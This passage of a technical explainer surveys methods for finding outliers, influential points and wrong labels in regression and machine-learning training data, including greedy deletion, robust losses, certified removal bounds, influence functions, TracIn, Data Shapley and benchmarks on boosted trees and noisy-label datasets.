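The third test uses a random tenth of the sparrow measurements that Konrad and Kuschnig examined, but fits a different regression. Removing one bird reverses the sign of the coefficient on head length. All the additive and greedy methods found that bird. NetApprox chose the wrong one, and both versions of FH-Gurobi had to remove four birds, more than 1% of the sample, to reverse the sign.

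The last column of the table gives running times on a laptop for simulated data with 75,000 examples and 50 inputs.

| Method | Cells | Houses | Sparrows | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding first-order scores | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | 0.03 seconds |
| Adding exact scores | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | 0.05 seconds |
| Greedy, first-order scores | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | 63 seconds |
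| Greedy, exact scores | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | 76 seconds |
| NetApprox | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | 60 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | 4 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi, warm-started | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | 66 minutes with only 10 inputs |

These examples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they do. The researchers reduced the housing and sparrow data so that one to three rows would make up about 1% of it, and they describe two other datasets, on tropical shrubs and forest trees, where every method succeeded. Still, only greedy removal with exact scores passed every test, and it took just over a minute. The researchers recommend it for least squares, along with scatter plots and leverage plots, which would have made most of these outliers easy to see.

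For more complicated models, refitting after every deletion may be too slow, and analysts still add up first-order scores. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* used these scores to identify thousands of genes whose results flip when less than 1% of the cells are dropped, including hundreds that flip when a single cell is dropped. If masking occurs in those models too, some of the genes that the scores did not flag may also be fragile.

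### Where greedy removal fails

Greedy removal can find a group of outliers only if at least one member looks influential at each step. Huang and colleagues construct a case where it fails, with 1,000 ordinary points at an input of 0 and ten outliers in a tiny clump at an input of −1. The fitted line passes through the clump, so the outliers have almost no residual, and deleting one barely changes the line because nine others remain in the same place. Deleting an ordinary point with a label of 3 lowers the average of the ordinary labels by 0.003, which tilts the line slightly more than deleting an outlier does. The greedy search therefore deletes ordinary points and never reaches the clump, although NetApprox does find it.

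If the clump is looser, greedy removal with exact scores works, but the first-order version fails to remove the last outlier. By then the line passes exactly through that point, so the point's residual and first-order score are zero.

Huang and colleagues know of no realistic data on which greedy removal with exact scores fails, but a duplicated record might be enough to make it fail. If someone entered the outlier at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) twice, deleting one copy would lower the slope by about one billionth. Deleting the ordinary point at (2.70, −4.85) would lower it by nearly eight billionths, so greedy removal would delete that point first. Removing exact duplicates beforehand would solve this problem, but not if the two records were only nearly identical.

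*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) gives a less visible case. One input to the regression is 1 for about 1% of the examples and 0 for the rest, and removing any 158 examples does not change the sign of the main coefficient. Slightly changing the zeros makes the sign depend on a small group of examples, which neither the additive nor the greedy search detects.

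### Fitting the majority first

Another approach is to start from a fit that the outliers can't dominate. Least median of squares chooses the line with the smallest median squared residual, instead of the smallest sum of squared residuals. In the five-point example with the two outliers at (100, 100), the line of slope −1 has residuals of 0, 0, 0, 200 and 200, so its median squared residual is 0. The line of slope 1 fits both outliers perfectly, but its median squared residual is 4. The method therefore chooses the line of slope −1, which leaves the outliers with large residuals. To counter masking, Atkinson in 1986 fitted subsamples by least median of squares to identify possible groups of outliers, then checked those points with measures of single-point influence.

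Least trimmed squares is a similar method that minimises the sum of the squared residuals over the best-fitting part of the data. The analyst decides how many examples to keep, say three quarters of them. A common algorithm fits a line, keeps the examples with the smallest residuals, refits and repeats. It must start from many small random samples. If it started from the ordinary least-squares fit to the one-outlier data, the outlier would be one of the first points kept, because its residual is 0.002.

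These methods assume that the model should fit the majority of the data, which isn't always true. In the gene data, about 97% of the cells are zero for both genes, so every line through the origin has a median squared residual of zero, and least median of squares can't determine the slope. In the two-population data, least median of squares would recover the slope of −1 but treat a real population as errors.

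The Huber loss is a milder remedy. It squares small residuals, but beyond a threshold the penalty grows linearly, which limits the influence of extreme labels. It does not protect against extreme inputs. In the one-outlier data, with a threshold of 1, a slope of −1 gives a penalty of about two million for the outlier alone, while a slope of 1 gives a total penalty of about 1,300, so the Huber fit also follows the outlier.

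The Huber loss is more useful when the inputs have no extreme values. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025) returns to the data on Progresa, the Mexican cash-transfer programme. The main input there is whether a village took part, which can't be extreme, but some households' recorded consumption is more than 20 standard deviations above the average. In five of the six regressions, reversing the estimated effect takes two to six times as many deletions with the Huber loss as with ordinary least squares.

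Azar and colleagues say that the Huber estimates closely match the original ones and seem to reaffirm the study. That is fair for the poor households, but for the others the estimate for the second survey round falls from 23.2 pesos to 11.2. Their threshold is also 1, and because consumption is measured in pesos, almost every residual must exceed it, which makes the fit close to a comparison of medians. As with microcredit profits, a more stable estimate of the effect on the typical household doesn't confirm the estimate of the average effect.

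### Proving that no small group exists

A search may fail to find a small group even when one exists. Moitra and Rohatgi showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can tell, for every dataset with many inputs, whether such a group exists. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore compute a lower bound on the number of deletions needed to change the sign.

The ACRE algorithm divides the effect of removing a group into two parts. One is the sum of the first-order scores, which for a group of k examples can't exceed the sum of the k largest. The other is the error in that sum, for which ACRE calculates a limit that holds for every group of k examples. Adding the two limits gives the most that deleting any k examples could change the estimate. If this is less than the size of the estimate, deleting k examples can't reverse its sign. The guarantee needs no assumptions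 about the data. A second algorithm, OHARE, handles inputs that record categories, such as countries, where deleting every member of a category would leave its coefficient undefined.

For the Progresa regressions, the certified minimum can be set beside the smallest groups that greedy removal found:

| Households and survey round | Sample | Certified minimum | Found by greedy removal | Found by greedy removal with the Huber loss |
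|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-poor, first | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-poor, second | 3,769 | 17 | 21 | 124 |
| Non-poor, third | 4,191 | 20 | 26 | 162 |
| Poor, first | 10,781 | 119 | 224 | 570 |
| Poor, second | 9,489 | 126 | 314 | 817 |
| Poor, third | 10,368 | 178 | 555 | 1,145 |

In the top row, the two least-squares figures are equal, so the answer is exactly five households. In the bottom row, it is between 178 and 555. The certificates cover only the sign of the effect, not its statistical significance.

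The gap is wider in a study of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, which has 3,895 observations and 209 inputs. Greedy removal reverses the finding after 110 deletions, while OHARE's certified minimum is 29. Before this work, no practical method could give a useful minimum for real datasets with four or more inputs. The main limitation is memory use, which grows with the square of the sample size. For the Oregon health insurance study, with over 20,000 people, the calculation took up to nine minutes and used about 50 gigabytes of memory.

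Simple designs don't need these certificates. In a trial with one yes-or-no input, the 15 deletions that raise the estimated effect the most always consist of the lowest results in the treatment group and the highest in the control group. The only unknown is how many to delete from each group, which leaves 16 possibilities to try. Freund and Hopkins include an algorithm for this design whose running time grows almost in proportion to the sample size.

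Azar and colleagues prove that removing a vanishingly small share of a large sample can't change a least-squares fit much, even if an adversary chooses which examples to remove. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails, and that the inputs vary enough in every direction. It doesn't cover removing a fixed share, such as 1%. When a handful of deletions overturns a result, they advise looking for heavy tails, related examples or inputs that barely vary. In the study of dictatorships, the deleted observations came from a few countries and years, so they were far from independent.

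Searches are also becoming faster. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) reports a method that handles millions of observations on a single processor thread, usually in less time than fitting the original model takes. The paper suggests using such searches to detect contamination and duplicated records, but warns that someone could also use them to steer a result by choosing which records to delete.

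### Outliers that cancel each other out

Outliers can also hide one another by pulling in opposite directions, and then even a test of the whole group may miss them. Konrad and Kuschnig find this in the data on rugged terrain and African incomes. Removing the Seychelles changes the coefficient by 0.077, which is statistically excessive, but removing Lesotho as well reduces the change to 0.046, which is not (p = 0.216). In data on crime in 1,994 American communities, four influential points cancel out in the same way. Removing two of them raises a coefficient by more than 22%, and then removing the other two lowers it by more than 10%. Each change is statistically excessive, but the combined change from removing all four is not.

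The result therefore depends on which group the analyst tests, and anyone who tests several groups has to correct for multiple testing. Repeating the search after each removal also helps. In the full sparrow data, removing a second bird after the one with the apparently swapped measurements raises the slope again, from 0.219 to 0.288. The second bird's head and leg bone have the same recorded length, which suggests another data entry error.

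## Estimating influence when a model is too costly to refit

Least squares has an exact formula for removing an example because its loss is a quadratic function of the parameters. Logistic regression, neural networks and boosted trees have no such formula, and refitting a large model once for every training example could take years. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used the influence function, a tool from robust statistics, to estimate the effect of removing each example after training the model only once.

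### The influence function

Training finds the parameters that minimise the average loss over the n training examples. The gradient of an example's loss measures how strongly the example pulls the parameters and in which direction. At the minimum, these pulls cancel out. If one example, z, receives a small extra weight ε, the parameters move until the pulls cancel again.

The distance they move depends on the Hessian, H, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If the parameters move by Δ, the average gradient changes by about HΔ. This change has to cancel the extra pull, ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of z's loss, so Δ is about −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Deleting z reduces its weight by 1/n and therefore moves the parameters by about H⁻¹∇L(z) / n. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the reference loss gives

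estimated change in reference loss = ∇L(reference)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) / n.

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the example's pull on the parameters, which removing the example eliminates. It is zero if the model already fits the example perfectly. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples, since the parameters move less in directions that more examples constrain. The first factor, ∇L(reference), determines whether the change makes the reference predictions better or worse.

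For squared loss, this reduces to the least-squares formula. On a line through the origin, the gradient of an example's loss is −2xr, where r is its residual, and the Hessian is 2Σx²/n. Deleting the example therefore changes the slope by −xr / Σx². This is the first-order influence with a minus sign, because deletion removes the example's contribution. With several inputs, the same steps give −(X′X)⁻¹xr. In the four-point example, deleting (4, 8) should lower the slope by 0.249. The gradient of the squared error at the reference point (5, 5) is 26.67, so the estimated change in the error is 26.67 × −0.249, or −6.64.

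| Example removed | Estimated change in squared error on (5, 5) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| (2, 2) | 1.90 | 2.36 |
| (3, 3) | 4.27 | 7.40 |
| (4, 8) | −6.64 | −7.11 |

All four signs are right. The close match in the last row is partly luck, because two mistakes offset each other. The formula understates how far the slope moves by more than half, but it also treats the error as falling at its initial rate throughout, although the fall slows. With the true movement of −0.533, the gradient would predict a fall of 14.22, twice the initial error.

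In this table, a negative number marks a harmful example, since removing it lowers the error. Koh and Liang's score has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of increasing an example's weight.

The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid this by computing the product H⁻¹∇L(reference) directly, repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. After that, scoring a training example takes one more gradient and a dot product. Later audits of reward models and fine-tuned language models depend on similar shortcuts.

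To check the estimates, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and picked a misclassified test image. They then deleted each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, refitting the model each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

### Repairing the labels of emails

Many later experiments followed the design of Koh and Liang's label-repair experiment. They took 4,147 training emails from the Enron1 spam dataset, reversed the spam label on a random 10%, and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They then simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects any wrong label. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss, and much faster than checking at random. The result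 held over 40 repetitions with different labels reversed.

In this experiment, Koh and Liang assumed that the person had no reference data to measure harm on, so they scored each email by its self-influence, which estimates how much worse the model would predict the email's label if that email were missing from the training data. For least squares, self-influence is proportional to the squared residual times the leverage, so it is closely related to Cook's distance. In a regression, it would therefore rank a wrong label higher on an example with extreme inputs than on an ordinary example with an equally large residual.

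A second experiment did measure influence on a reference case, and its harmful examples had correct labels. Koh and Liang predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using data on about 20,000 patients. Three of the 24 children under ten in the data had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of those predictions, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had returned were harmful and the fourth was helpful. Correcting or deleting the three records would have been the wrong remedy, because the errors came from removing the other 20 children.

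### Too many parameters for the number of examples

The first-order formula ignores an example's leverage, which matters more when a model has many parameters. In least squares, the examples' leverages add up to the number of parameters. A model with 10 parameters and 10,000 examples has an average leverage of 0.001, so ignoring it usually makes almost no difference. With 5,000 parameters the average is 0.5, and removing a typical example changes the parameters by about twice the estimated amount.

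Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by recomputing the Hessian without the example. In least squares, this gives the exact formula for removing one example, which divides the influence estimate by one minus the example's leverage. The correction for logistic regression has the same form, but the leverage also depends on the predicted probability. To estimate the effect of removing a group, they add up the corrected estimates for its members. The correction adds almost nothing to the running time.

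To find the change in reference loss, an auditor should put the corrected parameters into the model and recompute the loss. This gives the right answer in the four-point example, where multiplying the corrected parameter change by the gradient gives an impossible fall in loss of 14.22.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on five classification datasets of images, emails and sounds, with 512 to 3,294 inputs and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples. They removed groups containing 0.1% to 5% of the examples, some chosen at random and some because their members were similar, and refitted a logistic regression each time. The ordinary estimates typically fell short of the actual changes. The rescaled ones were close in almost every case, with the sound recordings a partial exception.

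Underestimating influence doesn't matter much for an audit if the ranking is right. If all examples have similar leverage, the ordinary scores are too small by about the same factor, so their order stays the same. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest this is why earlier researchers found that influence functions ranked groups well while understating their effects. But in their own test on pictures of cats and dogs, the ordinary scores also put the groups in the wrong order.

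They also added a picture of a car labelled "truck" to the training data and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for the same picture. Over many such pictures, the rescaled estimates were much closer to the actual changes than the ordinary ones were. This suggests that ordinary scores could miss some planted examples, although the researchers do not expect their method to be a secure defence against attackers.

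The ordinary estimates improved when there were many more examples than parameters. On film reviews with 512 inputs, the two methods agreed for large samples and differed more as the sample shrank. Strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, also made the two methods agree more closely, because the penalty resists changes in the parameters by an amount that does not depend on any example.

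All these tests used logistic regression, but the argument from leverage comes from least squares and applies there at least as strongly. Rubinstein and Hopkins also analyse least squares with normally distributed inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their rescaled estimate is reliable for removing up to about n/√d of n examples, where d is the number of inputs. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers only up to n/d². With 10,000 examples and 100 inputs, these limits are 1,000 examples and one example, respectively. But the analysis assumes that different examples pull the fit in nearly unrelated directions. Clumps of outliers violate this assumption, so the rescaled scores also fail under masking.

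### What the estimate means for a neural network

In a neural network, the estimate can be almost unrelated to the result of refitting. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared the two by deleting training examples one at a time. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss was 0.999 for logistic regression and 0.03 for a small neural network.

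They trace the disagreement to five sources:

1. Refitting usually starts from random parameters, while the influence function describes a small movement away from the trained ones. A network has many good solutions, and a fresh start can end at a different one.
2. The Hessian of a network often can't be inverted, so analysts add a constant to its diagonal, called damping. This has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the trained parameters.
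3. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Refitting from the trained parameters then mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula treats the response to a deletion as a straight line.
5. The product with the inverse Hessian is itself an approximation.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in networks for images, text and tables. The tables included two regression datasets, on the strength of concrete and the energy use of buildings. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function, rather than refitting.

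This function adjusts the trained network's parameters so that the network fits the deleted example less well, while its parameters and its predictions for the training data stay close to their current values. For squared loss, it keeps the predictions close by penalizing the squared difference between the new and old ones. The calculation therefore does not use the recorded labels of the other examples, and nothing in it favors a closer fit to them. The next table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three measures of a deletion's effect, for networks trained on 10% of the MNIST digits.

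| Network | Refit from the start | Refit from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each figure is based on only 20 deletions, so the differences within the first two columns mean little, but the last column is clearly different from both. Agreement is weaker for rankings, which matter more in an audit. For LeNet, the rank correlation in the last column is only 0.52.

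Koh and Liang had reported a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual effects of deletions in a neural network. Their test was easier because they restarted training from the trained parameters, which removes the first source of disagreement, and because they examined the 100 most influential examples, whereas Bae and colleagues deleted examples at random. Deleting a random example usually has so little effect that chance differences between training runs can hide it.

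Bae and colleagues argue that the new interpretation is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, and that for some purposes it is better than refitting, which mixes in the unwanted effect of longer training. That is reasonable for deciding which examples to inspect. But for a neural network, a high influence score is weak evidence that an example is harmful, so the auditor still has to retrain the model to check.

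### Adding up an example's effect during training

Other methods also use the parameters from earlier in training. Pruthi and colleagues proposed one, TracIn, in 2020 for neural networks, which learn through a long series of small steps. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain the idea with the simplest case, in which each step uses one training example. An example's score is then the total fall in the reference loss over the steps that used it. The scores of all the examples add up to the fall in reference loss over the whole of training.

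Real training uses many examples per step, so TracIn approximates this sum using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the gradient of the training example's loss by the gradient of the reference loss and by the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. A positive product means that a step to fit the training example would also reduce the reference loss. TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum.

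The choice of checkpoints can change the answer. If training starts with a slope of 0, the training example (4, 8) and the reference point (5, 5) both lie above the line, and a steeper line would fit both better. Their gradients are −64 and −50, and the positive product, 3,200, means that (4, 8) is rated helpful. At the final slope of 1.533, the gradients are −14.93 and 26.67, and the negative product, −398, means that it is rated harmful. Both ratings are correct, because the example helps to raise the line from 0 and then pulls it too far. A total dominated by early checkpoints would not show the harm that removing the example would reveal.

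### Averaging over many subsets

Data Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) reduces masking by measuring what an example adds to every possible set of the other examples. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. One way to calculate it is to add the training examples one at a time, record how much each reduces the reference loss, and average these reductions over all possible orders.

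Suppose there are three training examples, A at (1, 1) and two identical outliers, B and C, at (3, 9). The model is a line through the origin, and the reference data are one trusted point at (1, 1). With no training data, the model predicts 0, which gives a squared error of 1. Training on A alone gives a slope of 1 and no error. Training on B, C or both gives a slope of 3 and an error of 4. A with one outlier gives a slope of 2.8 and an error of 3.24, and all three examples give a slope of 2.895 and an error of 3.59.

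| Order of arrival | Reduction due to A | Reduction due to B | Reduction due to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | −3.24 | −0.35 |
| A, C, B | 1.00 | −0.35 | −3.24 |
| B, A, C | 0.76 | −3.00 | −0.35 |
| B, C, A | 0.41 | −3.00 | 0.00 |
| C, A, B | 0.76 | −0.35 | −3.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.41 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.72 | −1.66 | −1.66 |

Removing B from the full data lowers the error by only 0.35, because C keeps the line steep. Measured this way, the harm from the two outliers adds up to 0.70, but removing both would lower the error by 3.59. Their Shapley values add up to −3.31, which is much closer, because the average includes cases in which one outlier is added without the other. All three Shapley values add up to −2.59, the difference between the starting error of 1 and the final error of 3.59. The values depend on what the model predicts with no data, which is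 a matter of convention here.

Fitting a model on every subset soon takes too much computation, because 3 examples have 8 subsets but 30 have more than a billion. A version that Brophy and colleagues call SubSample reduces the computation by training only a few thousand models, on random subsets of the same size. An example's score is the difference in average loss between the models trained without it and the models trained with it.

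### A benchmark on boosted trees

Many regressions on tabular data use gradient-boosted decision trees, the family that includes XGBoost. On the concrete-strength dataset in the benchmark by Brophy and colleagues, four versions of these models had mean squared errors between 18.8 and 23.9, while the best alternative, a neural network, had an error of 50.6.

A boosted model first predicts the average label for every example. It then fits a small decision tree to the residuals, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the predictions, and repeats this up to a few hundred times. Each tree sorts the examples into groups, called leaves, by comparing some of their inputs with thresholds, and outputs the same number for every example in a leaf. Removing an example can change a threshold abruptly, so the model lacks the kind of gradient required to compute an influence function.

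Most methods in the benchmark avoid this by assuming that the thresholds stay fixed and only the numbers in the leaves change. LeafRefit recalculates those numbers without the example, and LeafInfluence approximates the result with derivatives. A faster version, LeafInfSP, ignores effects that pass through other examples. Brophy and colleagues' own BoostIn adapts TracIn by treating each tree as one step of training. For squared loss, a tree contributes to the score only if the training example and the reference example fall into the same leaf. The contribution is roughly the product of their residuals after that tree, times the learning rate, divided by the number of training examples in the leaf. The training example is helpful if the residuals have the same sign and harmful if they have opposite signs. TREX and TreeSim rely on how often two examples share leaves.

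The benchmark covers 22 datasets, of which eight are regressions:

| Dataset | Examples | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 768 | Cooling load of a building |
| Concrete | 1,030 | Compressive strength |
| Life | 2,928 | Life expectancy in a country and year |
| Wine | 6,497 | Quality score from 0 to 10 |
| Power | 9,568 | Hourly output of a power plant |
| Naval | 11,934 | Decay of a gas turbine |
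| Protein | 45,730 | A measure of protein structure |
| Obesity | 48,346 | Obesity rate in a region |

Brophy and colleagues ranked the methods on five tests. In four, they removed or relabelled the examples that a method rated most helpful, retrained the model and measured how much its predictions got worse. In the fifth, they corrupted 40% of the training labels and counted how many of the corrupted examples each method ranked among the most harmful. For regression, they replaced each corrupted label with a random number between the smallest and largest labels in the data.

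| Test | Methods that ranked highest |
|---|---|
| Remove examples that help one prediction | LeafRefit, with BoostIn and LeafInfluence close |
| Change the labels of examples that help one prediction | LeafRefit, then LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim |
| Remove examples that help many predictions | BoostIn and LeafInfSP |
| Randomise the labels of examples that help many predictions | BoostIn |
| Find corrupted labels | BoostIn and LeafInfSP, slightly ahead of ranking by loss |

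BoostIn is the practical choice because it is about four orders of magnitude faster than LeafInfluence. On average, setting up LeafInfluence and LeafRefit took longer than retraining the model without each example. Both were so slow that the main comparison uses only the 13 smaller datasets, six of which are for regression.

The last row is the most relevant for finding wrong labels, though, and there BoostIn found only about as many as sorting the examples by loss did. For squared loss, this means sorting by the size of the residual. The test may favor this simple score because the wrong labels were random numbers drawn from the whole range of labels, which are often far from the truth. The test doesn't show which method would find small errors, such as those from a sensor that reads 3% too high. The published rankings also pool classification with regression, so they don't establish which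 method is best for regression alone.

Leave-one-out retraining, which researchers often treat as the gold standard, correctly identified the single example whose removal most damaged a prediction. But removing the two examples it ranked highest did less damage, on average, than removing only the first, and for larger groups it was barely better than choosing at random.

Brophy and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds. Removing one example can move a threshold and send the reference example into a different leaf, which changes its prediction. Removing a second can move the threshold again and undo the change. They tried ranking the remaining examples again after every removal, the greedy strategy that worked best on outliers in least squares. This improved every method, but BoostIn and LeafRefit still overtook leave-one-out retraining as more examples were removed. In a boosted tree,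 an example can therefore meet the definition of harmful because of where a threshold happened to fall. Retraining without a group of flagged examples is a more dependable test than retraining without just one of them.

### Label errors in images and speech

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (February 2026) found that the ten most harmful training examples for one digit all had flipped labels, but only three of the ten for one chest X-ray did. It also measured how well the scores work across a whole dataset. For the digits, the researchers kept only the fours and nines and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the misclassified test images. A cut-off of 0.5 flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.4% of the others. With roughly 1,190 flipped labels among 11,791 images, that means about 1,100 images were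 flagged, of which about 96% were mislabelled. However, the researchers knew which labels they had flipped, and an auditor who didn't would have had trouble choosing the cut-off.

The X-ray scores separated the two groups much less clearly. Again, only one class had flipped labels, this time 20% of the scans that showed fluid around the lungs. If the two classes were about equal in size, ten random scans would include about one flipped label, and three or more would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the 20% figure suggests, but it still comes from a single test scan.

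The X-rays may be harder to learn, but the method also changed between the two tests. For the digits, the researchers used the diagonal of the Hessian for all of a small network. For the X-rays, they used a network with 11 million parameters and computed the Hessian for its last layer only, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the images or the approximation caused the decline.

The formula carries over from classification to regression because it needs only a loss with derivatives, but the detection rates don't. Flipping a label between two classes is the largest error possible, whereas a wrong number can be off by any amount, and its effect on the model grows with its residual. A regression model also has no misclassified cases to start from, because every prediction is off by some amount. If the auditor averages over all the reference data, the gradients of predictions that are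 too high and too low partly cancel. With reference points at (5, 5) and (5, 10), for example, the four-point model has gradients of 26.67 and −23.33, so averaging them gives every training example a score close to zero.

Gao (2022), in *The Sillwood Technologies System for the VoiceMOS Challenge 2022*, used influence scores on a real regression problem with no planted errors. The task was to predict how natural synthetic speech sounds to listeners, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gao fine-tuned a speech network with 93 million parameters, first on English recordings and then on 136 Mandarin clips labelled with listeners' average ratings. Gao then computed influence for the final layer only, and replaced the reference data with the training clips that the model predicted worst. Two clips had scores about ten times higher than the rest. Gao listened to both, judged their ratings too high for their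 sound quality, and removed them.

The results on the test clips, averaged over five random seeds, were mixed:

| Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error per clip | 0.317 ± 0.102 | 0.298 ± 0.031 |
| Mean squared error per speech system | 0.177 ± 0.105 | 0.156 ± 0.028 |
| Rank correlation per speech system | 0.962 ± 0.010 | 0.957 ± 0.006 |

The errors fell by much less than the variation between seeds, and the rank correlation, which decided the competition, got slightly worse. Gao acknowledges that the variation between seeds makes it difficult to claim an improvement. The experiment also had no control that removed two random clips.

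Gao's scores are questionable for two reasons. The paper first describes positive values as helpful, then calls the clips with the most positive values the most unhelpful, so it is unclear which end of the list Gao examined. Gao also trained the network with absolute error, whose second derivative with respect to the prediction is zero except at a perfect fit, so the Hessian contains little information about how strongly the other clips resist changes to the model's parameters. Koh and Liang had a similar problem with the hinge loss, a classification loss made of two straight lines. Their estimates were far too large until they smoothed the corner where the lines meet, after which the correlation with refitting was 0.95. Gao does not describe smoothing the absolute error in this way.

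## Five datasets with known measurement errors

Gao removed two speech clips but could confirm that their ratings were wrong only by listening to them. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by assembling five regression datasets in which every example has two labels. They train the model only on the recorded label and use the other, a better measurement of the same quantity, to check which recorded labels are wrong.

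| Dataset | Quantity to predict | Recorded label | True label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air CO | Carbon monoxide in the air | Chemical sensor prone to drift | Certified reference analyser | 5.1% |
| Metaphor | Novelty of a metaphor | Average of five crowd workers | Expert annotators | 6.6% |
| Stack | Politeness of requests on Stack Exchange | One of five raters, picked at random | Median of the five | 11.9% |
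| Wiki | Politeness of requests on Wikipedia | One of five raters, picked at random | Median of the five | 23.0% |
| Telomere | A simulated laboratory measurement | True value plus simulated error | Known function of the inputs | 4.7% |

The errors in the first four datasets occurred naturally, while those in the last were added to imitate the noise of real laboratory work. In the politeness data, the "true" label depends on agreement among raters, so a rater who sincerely finds a request rude counts as wrong if the other four disagree. In every dataset, Zhou and colleagues counted only atypically large differences between the two labels as errors, so the percentages depend on the threshold they chose.

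### Dividing the residual by two kinds of uncertainty

A correct label can have a large residual because of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar examples, and collecting more of them reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in the labels of examples with identical inputs. Collecting more of these examples won't reduce it, but recording another relevant input might.

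Zhou and colleagues estimate both for every example. For the epistemic part, u, they draw many random samples from the data with replacement, refit the model on each, and take the standard deviation of the resulting predictions. This technique is called the bootstrap. For the aleatoric part, σ, they train a second model to predict the size of the residual from the inputs. They then divide the out-of-sample residual by either the sum of the two estimates or their geometric mean:

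S₁ = |residual| / (u + σ)  and  S₂ = |residual| / √(uσ).

They call these veracity scores, although a high score marks a label as suspicious.

Suppose four houses each sold for 20,000 more than the model predicted. In thousands, the scores might be:

| House | u | σ | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On an estate of near-identical houses | 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| A remote farmhouse | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
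| In a street with many sales at very varied prices | 1 | 16 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| In a village with a few comparable sales | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

A gap of 20,000 is suspicious for the house on the estate but ordinary for the farmhouse. The two scores rank the houses in the last two rows differently. S₂ uses the geometric mean, which is small whenever either uncertainty is small, so it ranks the house in the varied street above the one in the village, while S₁ ranks the village house higher.

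In a synthetic example with 27 wrong labels, S₁ found 19 and the plain residual found 6. Each wrong label is off by 2, but for large values of one input the correct outcomes split into two branches, up to 2 above and below the average. A correct label on one of these branches can therefore have as large a residual as a wrong label elsewhere. S₁ divides by σ, which lowers the scores of the labels on the branches.

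The scores can't help much in finding errors that are small compared with the scatter in correct labels. Suppose the model is perfect and correct labels scatter around its predictions with a standard deviation of 1. A label shifted by 1 then has a larger residual than a randomly chosen correct label only 64% of the time. For shifts of 2 and 3, the figures are 86% and 97%.

The scores also depend on where the errors occur. Zhou and colleagues prove that S₁ is at least as likely as the residual to rank a wrong label above a correct one if u + σ is no larger for the wrong label than for the correct one. Conversely, if a sensor fails mostly in rare weather, its errors occur where the model is uncertain, and dividing by the uncertainty lowers their rank.

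### Results with a model trained on true labels

In their first test on the five datasets, Zhou and colleagues trained the models on the true labels, then scored the recorded ones. They compared the rankings by precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong labels that the ranking flags. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two over all cut-offs. It equals 1 for a perfect ranking, and for a random one it roughly equals the share of all labels that are wrong.

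With S₁, this area was 13% to 139% larger than with the plain residual on the carbon monoxide data, depending on the type of model, and 63% to 93% larger on the metaphors. It was 2% to 14% larger on the two politeness datasets. On the telomere data, where the residual already worked well, the change ranged from −1% to 4%. S₂ did better than S₁ on the metaphors, but on the telomere data it was up to 16% worse than the residual.

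This test suits someone who has a trusted archive and wants to check new data against it. But an auditor usually has to train the model on the same labels that need checking, and the wrong ones distort both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates.

### Removing the worst labels and refitting

To reduce this distortion, Zhou and colleagues filter the data:

1. Score every label, using out-of-sample predictions.
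2. Remove the worst k per cent of the examples.
3. Refit the model on the rest and measure its out-of-sample fit on the whole dataset, including the removed examples.
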